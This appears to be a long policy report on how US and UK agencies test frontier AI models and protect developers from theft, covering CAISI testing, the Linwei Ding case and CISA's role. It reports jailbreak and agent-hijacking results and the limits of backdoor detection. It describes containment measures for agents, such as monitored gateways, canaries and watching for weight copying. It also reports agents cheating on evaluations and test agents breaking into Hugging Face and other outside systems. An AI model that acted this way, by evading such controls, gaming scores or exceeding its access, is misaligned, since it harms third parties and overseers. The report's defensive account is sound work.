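Next the staff choose the tasks. The Cyber team might place the model in a simulated network with a flawed program and a hacker's usual tools, then count how often it breaks in over many attempts. CAISSI's draft guidance on benchmarks recommends writing down beforehand what a test should measure and how people will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Automated tests work best for structured tasks with answers that a computer can check. They work less well when a person and a model solve a problem together, as many real attackers would. Partly for this reason,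 the Cyber team also runs tests with human help.

Good test questions are hard to write, and they lose their value if developers train models on them. CAISSI and the company Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale kept the data private to prevent such training, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. The models often answered questions even when they had identified them as potentially dangerous. Agents can also cheat, for example by looking up a published solution, so staff have to read the records of what an agent did before trusting its score.

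Some tests need classified material, such as details of weapons or US agencies' methods. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where staff need clearances and the developer must make the model available on an approved system. A classified test can be more realistic, but an engineer at the developer who lacks a clearance may learn only that the model performed worryingly well, without seeing the questions.

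Experts from other agencies comment through TRAINS, a taskforce on testing AI's risks to national security, which the centre set up in November 2024 and chairs. Its first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The experts can also join the testing. A weapons chemist from a national laboratory can judge whether a model's answer goes beyond what is in textbooks, which a software engineer at CAISI probably could not do.

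Finally, the centre returns its findings to the developer, and the Frontier Assessment team may brief officials. In 2025, for example, CAISI's staff found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with agent hijacking could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

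There is less public evidence of such results from 2026. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AISI and none found by the US centre. Developers may have fixed some problems without crediting the centre, and they could not publish classified results. No developer has a legal duty to act on what the centre finds. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that the centre also has far fewer engineers and much less computing power than the companies (Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

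### The GLM-5.2 assessment

The centre publishes some of its work on Chinese models. Z.ai, one of the six companies that US agencies later accused of large-scale distillation, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Anyone can download the model, so the testers needed no agreement with Z.ai. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the release.

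The staff gave Chinese and US models sets of tasks and placed the results on a common scale. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points below it has odds of 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9 per cent. At 200 points below, the chance is about 24 per cent. The staff also calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals, because a model may do better or worse on a different set of tasks.

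CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind the US models overall and four months behind in hacking. These gaps are based on release dates, so they leave out any stronger models that US developers had not yet released.

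The results on security were mixed, though GLM-5.2 seemed potentially harder to hijack and jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison, according to NIST (2026). In the centre's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the most secure one complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those based on US models to follow instructions that the testers had planted to mislead them.

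Such results help a company or ministry decide whether to trust a model with its email. They also help US developers estimate how long their lead lasts, and so how long a stolen method might stay valuable. But they can't show how a rival caught up, because better research, more chips, distillation and theft could all produce the same score. An investigator who suspects copying needs other evidence, such as account records or intercepted messages.

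The tests also reveal little about what happens once someone has the weights. NIST warned that the jailbreak tests covered only attacks through prompts, and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same. CAISI is also responsible for looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models, but failing to find one does not prove that a model has none, because a backdoor may respond only to a trigger that no tester tried.

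It is unclear how much of this work will stay public. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, but NIST released the one on GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The restriction may have been temporary, or may have applied only to some models.

### Keeping an unreleased model safe in government hands

Government testing gives spies another way to reach a model. Testers may hold passwords for a version without safeguards, records of its answers, and a list of tricks that get past the model's safeguards. A spy with the passwords could use the model, or train another model on its answers, without copying the weights. The tricks might also work on the public version until the developer fixes the flaws they exploit.

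Under the June executive order, developers can give the government access to a model on conditions that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use. For staff, this means using named accounts, keeping results on approved computers, and not discussing the model with colleagues who aren't working on it. Separately, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without authorisation. The insider-risk condition applies to the testers, who would be obvious targets for foreign intelligence services.

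During tests, AI models have broken into outside organisations' systems, including an Australian government website, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of a Politico story. NIST, NSA and CISA advise on how to prevent this in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The advice draws partly on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

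National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe the measures in more detail. Several of them would be part of a test engineer's normal work:

- Give the agent only the access its task requires, on machines that nobody will use again.
- Let it connect only to approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor.
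- Watch for ways it could copy its own weights or run where nobody is looking.
- Plant canaries, such as decoy files outside the permitted area, which raise an alarm when an agent reaches them.
- Start or restart a test only when senior leaders accept the risk.

Many of these measures would also slow down a human thief. A gateway that stops an agent from sending out its weights can stop an employee from sending them out, if the employee can't change the gateway's settings.

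Staff are supposed to assume an agent will find mistakes in the set-up, so before the test they attack their own controls and monitors, using both people and AI systems. They also need to decide beforehand when to shut an agent down, including when a monitor fails. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that an incident may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. After a shutdown, investigators may need the weights and the test environment as evidence, so someone may have to keep a potentially dangerous model intact and secure rather than delete it.

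The October practices are voluntary and apply to organisations that evaluate AI agents as well as those that train them. Before agreeing to share a model, a developer could reasonably ask CAISI which of the practices it follows in its own tests.

### From test results to guidance

Staff consult outsiders on much of what they write. More than 400 people from companies, universities, government and civil society took part in the NIST workshop on AI incidents, and a group of organisations that develop or test agents commented on the October practices. For the benchmark guidance, CAISI published a draft and took public comments until 31 March 2026. Consultation is slow, but it lets the people who will have to follow the advice point out what would not work. They can also press for weaker advice, so staff need enough technical knowledge to distinguish real practical problems from self-serving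 objections.

Some of the hardest arguments are over definitions. In the October practices, a "control incident" means that an agent took significant action nobody had instructed it to take and got past limits its operator set. If a foreign hacker hijacks the agent, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, even though the operator never wanted them. The distinction makes sense in principle because a hijacked agent and an agent that gets past its limits on its own need different fixes, but staff may not know which they are dealing with on the first day of an investigation.

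The agencies ask companies to report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. Analysts at both could use these reports to spot a weakness that several developers share, but companies choose what to send. Any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA still applies.

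NIST's next task is to update its main guide to handling computer security incidents. MeriTalk reported that one part would cover cyberattacks involving AI systems and another, if added, would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended harm. NIST also plans to look at what developers should log. This may be the most useful part for theft investigators, who need a company's records to trace a stolen file.

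### The classified framework in the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, put the Treasury secretary, the NSA director and the CISA director, rather than CAISI, in charge of the government's classified benchmark for frontier models. They have to consult several others, including the Commerce Department through NIST. The order gave them 60 days to develop the benchmark and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

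The benchmark measures advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides whether a model that reaches a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and Defense Department officials. The NSA director does not have to consult the Commerce Department. Because the threshold concerns hacking, a model dangerous only because of its skill in biology would fall outside the definition. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

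A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. For example, if a company plans to let banks and power companies use a new model from 1 March 2027, the government could have access as early as 30 January. The 30 days are counted back from this limited release, which may come well before the public one. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

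The order bars anyone from reading this section as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A company can therefore release a model without taking part, and the order sets no penalty for doing so.

The White House met the 1 August deadline and announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It kept the benchmark and thresholds classified, and did not publish the framework, although the framework is not classified. It also did not say when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026)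 wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

### Who has joined

The White House has not said which companies have joined. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but that does not mean they joined. The framework is separate from the voluntary testing agreements with CAISSI and from the voluntary one-page White House accord of 29 September, in which companies promised internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

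| Company | Testing agreement with CAISSI, as of May 2026 | Reportedly reviewed the draft framework | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Meta | None announced | Not reported | Yes |
| Nvidia | None announced | Not reported | Yes |

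The accord has firmer public dates than the framework. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Those auditors will work for the companies, so the accord does not replace government testing.

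Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the government's preferences already affect releases. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them, enikos.gr reported. A senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model and said it was working with the US government to widen access. However, Anthropic could have agreed to the request without joining the framework.

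It is debatable whether the arrangement is really voluntary. Conner's full title calls it a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System", despite the order's ban on licensing. The government has other ways to pressure developers. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. A developer deciding whether to share its next model will remember these actions, even though the law lets it refuse.

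If the benchmark's tasks became public, developers could train their models to pass or fail them, and hostile states could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA. But keeping the tasks secret also prevents outsiders from catching errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations independently, while cleared officials keep the final decision.

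These centres have secure buildings and take no money from the developers. They would be less independent of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, of which the NSA is part. Another round of review would also take time, and the government may have a model for only 30 days. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital network or a water company could find out how to qualify. This proposal is easier to carry out, and NIST could do it without revealing anything about the benchmark.

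## Responding to intrusions and insider theft at CISA and the FBI

CISA and the FBI do much of their work with an AI developer after an intrusion or insider theft. CISA's staff help the company remove an intruder and secure its systems, while FBI agents find out who was responsible.

### From a suspicious transfer to a federal case

Suppose an AI developer's security team sees an engineer's account sending large files to a cloud storage service that the company doesn't use. The engineer may be stealing the files, or a foreign hacker may have the engineer's password. The team stops the transfer, saves the logs before the system overwrites them, and calls the company's lawyers. An insider-threat analyst compares the account's activity with the engineer's duties, travel and badge records. Large companies employ such analysts. Federal agencies do too, mainly to protect their own secrets.

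The company can call the nearest FBI field office or CISA's operations centre, which is open day and night. A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, put the FBI in charge of investigating significant cyber incidents and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, in charge of helping victims protect their systems. Whichever agency hears first is supposed to tell the other, so one call should be enough. But a company that suspects an employee would normally start with the FBI, because CISA doesn't investigate people.

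CISA's incident responders work on a private network only if the company asks them to. They try to find out how the intruder got in, which other machines and accounts the intruder reached, and whether the intruder left a way to return. Threat hunters look for intruders who have not set off an alarm. They can search for traces found at one victim on the networks of federal civilian agencies, where CISA has much more authority. A large developer's engineers may be as good as CISA's, but they can't see what the same attacker did to other victims.

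At the FBI, a cyber agent would copy the affected machines, interview staff and use a subpoena to find out who rents the storage account. If a foreign state might be involved, a counterintelligence agent would join the case and check whether the engineer or the server had appeared in earlier investigations. A company liaison, whom the FBI often calls a private sector coordinator, would keep in touch with the developer's lawyers and security chief. It helps if they have met before the incident, or the company may spend the first day working out whom to trust.

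Agency investigators sometimes learn more by watching an intruder for a few days, but a developer whose model weights are being stolen can't wait that long. Responders may also destroy evidence if they rebuild a machine before anyone has copied its data, so they need to know enough about evidence to preserve it while working quickly.

Prosecutors often join a case within days, because agents normally need one to apply to a judge for a search warrant. They also decide whether the facts support a charge of stealing trade secrets, breaking into a computer or spying. The developer's lawyers may worry that a trial would reveal the secrets they want to protect. Judges can limit what becomes public, but the developer should discuss this with prosecutors before they bring charges.

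Some companies will also have a duty to report. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, requires CISA to write a rule under which critical infrastructure companies must report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. A developer's lawyers need to check whether the rule is in force and covers their company. Listed companies must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The FBI handles requests to delay disclosure, which is another reason to call it early.

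### What the company may share

The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is also called CISA, like the agency. The law allows companies to voluntarily share threat information with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of the server that received the files, and defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking that server.

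A company that meets the conditions of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is protected from lawsuits over sharing information and from antitrust claims, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). The information is also exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The law limits how regulators can use the information against the company.

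Before sharing threat indicators, the company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. It generally has to send the indicators to the government through the Homeland Security system that CISA runs to be protected from lawsuits. Giving them only to an FBI agent is legal but may not bring that protection, so a careful lawyer also sends them to CISA.

The 2015 law is better suited to hacking than to theft by employees. An engineer's emails, travel records and personnel file are mostly not threat indicators, so the company has to rely on its employment contracts and on subpoenas or warrants from the FBI. The law may also be poorly suited to distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reported that the September 2026 advisory recommends sharing addresses, domains and timing patterns to expose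 copying campaigns. But the law does not count an action as a threat if it only violates consumer terms of service. That exclusion may not cover copiers who use false identities or stolen accounts, and developers' business terms are not consumer terms, but a lawyer could still reasonably hesitate to approve the sharing.

Congress has also let the law lapse twice. It expired on 30 September 2025, returned under a short extension, and expired again on 30 January 2026. Four days later President Trump signed a renewal until 30 September 2026, which Congress backdated to the first lapse, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The backdating helped companies that had kept sharing, but they could not have counted on it at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that CISA had said it would keep its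 automated sharing system running during a lapse. Even so, some organisations stopped sharing until the protections returned, according to Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026).

The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a ten-year renewal as section 1706 of its defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Government funding ends on the same day as the law, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid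 government shutdown* reported that Congress still had no agreed funding plan on 30 November. A company sharing indicators after 11 December should first check that the law is still in force.

### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped the chips in its data centres run AI work efficiently. His job gave him access to much of what he took. The stolen files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival could have used the trade secrets in the case to build machines for training AI models, though they did not include model weights.

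The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) gives a detailed timeline of alleged events. A jury later accepted the central allegations about theft.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account |
| June 2022 | Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offers him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China and meets investors on Rongshu's behalf |
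| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of the first series of uploads |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second account, and Google detects it |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
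| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, locks his laptop, checks his past activity and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI carries out its first search |
| 5 March 2024 | A grand jury indicts him |

Google had software to detect confidential data leaving its network. Ding got past it by copying text from the source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* cites prosecutors as saying that an intern did this several times.

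More than 19 months passed between the first upload and the day Google discovered the full extent of the copying. The evidence was in Google's logs, but nobody had connected it with Ding. Investigators did not find the older uploads after the warning in early December, but only three weeks later, when they had learned about the investor conference. In the meantime, according to the dates in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after signing the statement that he no longer had any. An analyst who had searched his whole upload history on 8 December could probably have prevented the download.

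The FBI moved much faster. Its agents made their first search eight days after Google's discovery and one day before Ding's one-way flight to Beijing. A week later, they searched his two personal accounts under another warrant and found more than 500 confidential files. Google said it had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement", according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. One case can't show how long such thefts usually go unnoticed, and undiscovered thefts don't reach court. But a faster FBI response would have made little difference here, because the long delay came before anyone called the agents.

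### Why the espionage convictions failed

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, and raised the number of files he allegedly stole to more than 1,000, according to the Justice Department. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for trade secret theft. To convict him of it, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

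Ding's lawyers argued that he never used the files, gave them to anyone or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

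In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions. He wrote in his order that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he promised to help China build world-class computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after the copying he was charged with ended in April, so the application was weak evidence of what he had intended when he took the files.

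On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news account, while the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and said a sentence without prison was hard to accept. He also ordered Ding to repay about $189,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Mint reports $25,000.

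A year in prison may not deter someone who expects to make a fortune from a start-up. The defence argued that the damage to Ding's career was deterrent enough, since no technology company would trust him again. This argument is weaker for a thief who plans to work abroad. Ding had a ticket to Beijing and might never have faced a US court if the FBI had come two days later.

### Counterintelligence before a theft

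FBI counterintelligence agents also meet with companies when nothing is wrong. They explain how foreign intelligence services approach staff, and that an approach can look like an ordinary job offer or an invitation to speak at a conference. They also ask about unusual approaches and tell the company whom to call. The San Francisco field office does this work in Silicon Valley, and its head credited cooperation with Google for the result in the Ding case.

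The ruling in August gives agents a reason to get involved early. To prove espionage, they need messages, payments or witnesses from the time of the copying, and the suspect may have deleted the messages by the time a company calls. Agents have more options if they hear about an undisclosed foreign job while the employee still works at the company. Agents also need to tell the company when the evidence suggests ordinary greed, because the right response to a dishonest founder may differ from the response to a foreign intelligence operation.

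Agents and insider-threat analysts have to avoid suspecting staff because they were born in China. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it unfairly targeted people of Chinese origin. Such suspicion is unfair and discourages staff from reporting attempts to recruit them, and developers depend heavily on engineers born abroad. Ding's hundreds of uploads to a personal account and his undisclosed senior post at another company were better warning signs than his nationality.

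### CISA's playbook and the clearing house

CISA works with AI companies mainly through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which brings company security teams together with federal agencies. In January 2025 it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, after two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies practised responding to an attack on an AI system. The playbook has checklists of what to send CISA, such as how the company noticed the incident and which models and data it affected. It also explains how CISA's staff check a report, combine it with others and decide whom to warn. Companies take part voluntarily, and the playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect what they share.

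The government has since added to the playbook piecemeal. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for Homeland Security to lead an information-sharing centre for AI security threats, and for CISA to cover AI in its general incident-response playbooks. The October 2026 practices then added advice on agents that get past their limits. Those practices direct reports to CAISSI and the NSA, however, so a developer may now have to work out which agency to tell about which kind of incident. A liaison officer who can answer that in one phone call would save the company time.

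Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearing house, deals with software flaws rather than thefts. The June 2026 executive order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it. Its staff check reports of flaws, coordinate who scans which software, and decide which repairs should come first. Without coordination, several companies could use their models to scan the same program and overwhelm its few maintainers with identical reports.

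Developers supply models that find software flaws, but they also run software that may contain such flaws. If an incident responder finds that an intruder used an unknown flaw to reach a developer's servers, the clearing house could help get a fix to everyone else who runs the same software. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI cyber official, told Federal News Network in *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* that the concept was sound, but warned that organisations could be overwhelmed by technical findings if they lacked the staff to act on them. She would judge the clearing house by whether it makes companies without access to frontier models measurably safer, which is a better test than the number of flaws it processes.

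### CISA's staff losses

CISA had about 3,400 employees in January 2025. By the end of May it had 2,540, according to Homeland Security's plan for a government shutdown, and by the end of the year it had roughly 2,400. It lost almost 30 per cent of its staff in a year through resignation offers, early retirement, dismissals and transfers.

Some of the losses directly affected the jobs described here. Lisa Einstein, CISA's first chief AI officer, left in early 2025, months after her appointment. That spring CISA told its threat hunters that they would lose Censys and VirusTotal, two commercial tools that help analysts identify hostile servers and files. It also cut contractors who tested networks by attacking them.

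CISA's leaders responded to critics by saying that the agency had drifted into matters such as online misinformation and was returning to its core mission of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. That could justify closing some programmes, but it does not explain losing incident responders or threat hunters. In a November 2025 memo reported by Cybersecurity Dive, the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told staff that about 40 per cent of posts in key mission areas were vacant and announced plans to hire. The memo is more convincing than the public response because he had no reason to exaggerate the problem to his own staff.

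The effect on AI work is harder to measure. CISA still helped write the distillation advisory and the October practices, and the June order gave it new tasks, including directives to speed up the defence of civilian agencies. Nick Andersen was still its acting director when the advisory came out. Writing guidance takes fewer people than sending responders to several victims at once, so these publications do not prove that CISA could handle a major intrusion at a developer. An applicant could ask how many people are on the team, how many posts are vacant, and how many incidents at AI companies it has worked on in the past year.

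### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, and had been dealing with it for about a week before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source.

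It is unclear what part, if any, CISA or the FBI played. The most detailed public accounts of what the agents had done came from OpenAI, the company responsible, and from two outside research organisations to which it had given access, METR and Redwood Research, rather than from a federal investigation. The FBI may have been investigating quietly, and Hugging Face may not have asked CISA for help.

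A responder could use most of the usual methods in such a case, because stolen passwords and strange connections look much the same whether a person or an agent is behind them. Recognising whose agents they are is harder. A victim would naturally call the FBI or CISA, while the company running the agents would report to CAISSI and the NSA under the October practices. Unless someone compares the two reports quickly, the government could keep looking for a foreign hacker when it already has the information to identify whose agents were responsible.

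It is also unclear how the law applies when an AI agent attacks a target nobody chose. Counterintelligence agents have no case if no foreign power is involved, and the main federal hacking law generally punishes intentional access, not carelessness in running a test. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". That clearly covers a criminal who sends an agent to steal, but it is much less clear that it covers a developer whose agents picked the target themselves. An FBI agent might spend weeks on such a case before prosecutors could say whether it was a crime.

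## Protecting AI developers in the United Kingdom and allied countries

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Three public bodies help such companies. If a developer hired a researcher from abroad, rented a building for her team and started training a model, NPSA, the protective security authority within MI5, would advise on screening the researcher and securing the building. The NCSC would advise on the network and help if someone broke into it. AISI would test the finished model for dangerous abilities and try to get past its safeguards.

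In Britain, MI5 collects intelligence on foreign spies and the police make the arrests, while in the United States the FBI does both. Under the National Security Act 2023, stealing a trade secret carries up to 14 years in prison if prosecutors can show that the thief acted for a foreign power or meant to benefit one. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed for lack of evidence, and a British case could fail for the same reason.

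### The NCSC's AI posts

GCHQ recruits for the NCSC and advertised several AI posts there in 2026. One was for a security architect in Manchester, who researches how to design secure systems around AI "rather than building or securing models directly", according to GCHQ's *NCSC AI Security Architect*. The architect studies how AI agents fit into cloud services and login systems, evaluates security tools, and helps write the NCSC's guidance on using generative AI safely. For example, if a company wants an agent to answer its email, the architect might work out which files the agent needs to open and how to limit the damage if a malicious message hijacks it. This work mostly helps organisations that use AI. It also helps AI developers, whose own engineers work with agents, but the job involves little work on protecting model weights.

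A senior AI technologist in London or Manchester may test AI agents for weaknesses, analyse malware, look for software flaws or build AI tools for the NCSC, according to GCHQ's *NCSC Senior AI Technologist*. GCHQ used the notice to recruit for several departments, so the work could vary widely between hires.

The technologist lead has similar tasks and more responsibility. According to GCHQ's *NCSC Senior AI Technologist Lead*, the lead also gives technical advice to public bodies and private companies, and deals with leading technology companies. Of the advertised posts, this one seems the most likely to involve regular contact with a frontier developer, though GCHQ does not name any.

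Developers compete with the rest of the country for the NCSC's time. The centre has said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In late November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six. One attack, which he said AI had assisted, forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. An incident manager handling a case like that will probably give lower priority to a developer's stolen code.

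### From guidelines to a standard

Much of the NCSC's help to developers is written guidance. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published guidelines for secure AI system development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The British government built on them in January 2025 with a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI. It then took the code to ETSI, a European standards body with members around the world.

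ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025, which drew on the British public consultation about the code, according to Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop*. That December it issued a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the 2023 guidelines and the code. One of the standard's definitions still refers to "the voluntary Code".

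National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across AI's whole life cycle, but only European standards bodies have to adopt it. Developers can ignore it unless a contract or law requires them to follow it.

The standard has 13 principles, which cover a system from its design to its disposal. Under each, ETSI separates requirements, which anyone claiming to comply has to meet, from recommendations. These bear most directly on theft and sabotage:

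| Subject | What ETSI asks of a developer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | "Proportionate protections" where they could be confidential | Required |
| Workspaces | Separate environments for developing and tuning models, where people have only the access they need | Required |
| Access for customers' software | Controls against attacks, such as limits on the rate of requests | Required |
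| Model files given to others | A published hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file | Required |
| Public training data | A record of where it came from and how the developer got it | Required |
| The same data, in detail | The web address and the time of collection | Recommended |
| Security testing | Independent testers with relevant skills | Recommended |
| Model outputs | Checks that users can't work out secret features of the model or its training data | Recommended |

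The requirement on customers' software is the most relevant to distillation. If a developer limits every account to 1,000 requests a day, someone who wants a million answers would need 1,000 days with one account but only one day with 1,000 accounts. For the limit to slow copying, the developer also has to spot accounts that belong together, for instance because they share payment details or send similar prompts. ETSI leaves this to the developer, so two companies could both comply even if one company's model was much easier to copy than the other's.

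The standard is even vaguer about weights, because it does not specify which attackers the "proportionate protections" should stop. RAND's security levels are more useful here. A developer could meet ETSI's standard and still fall far short of SL4, the level meant to withstand most operations by leading state hacking groups. ETSI has published a guide with examples and a document on assessing compliance, but a frontier developer would still need advice on what is proportionate when the likely thief is a state. An NCSC adviser who knows the attackers can help with that.

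The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under British cyber security law and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The bill would probably affect developers more than any of the guidance, because the companies that run their data centres would have to obey it. The government also scheduled a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December 2026. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, though the government's plans for them focus more on keeping AI under human control than on preventing theft.

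### Insiders, premises and investors

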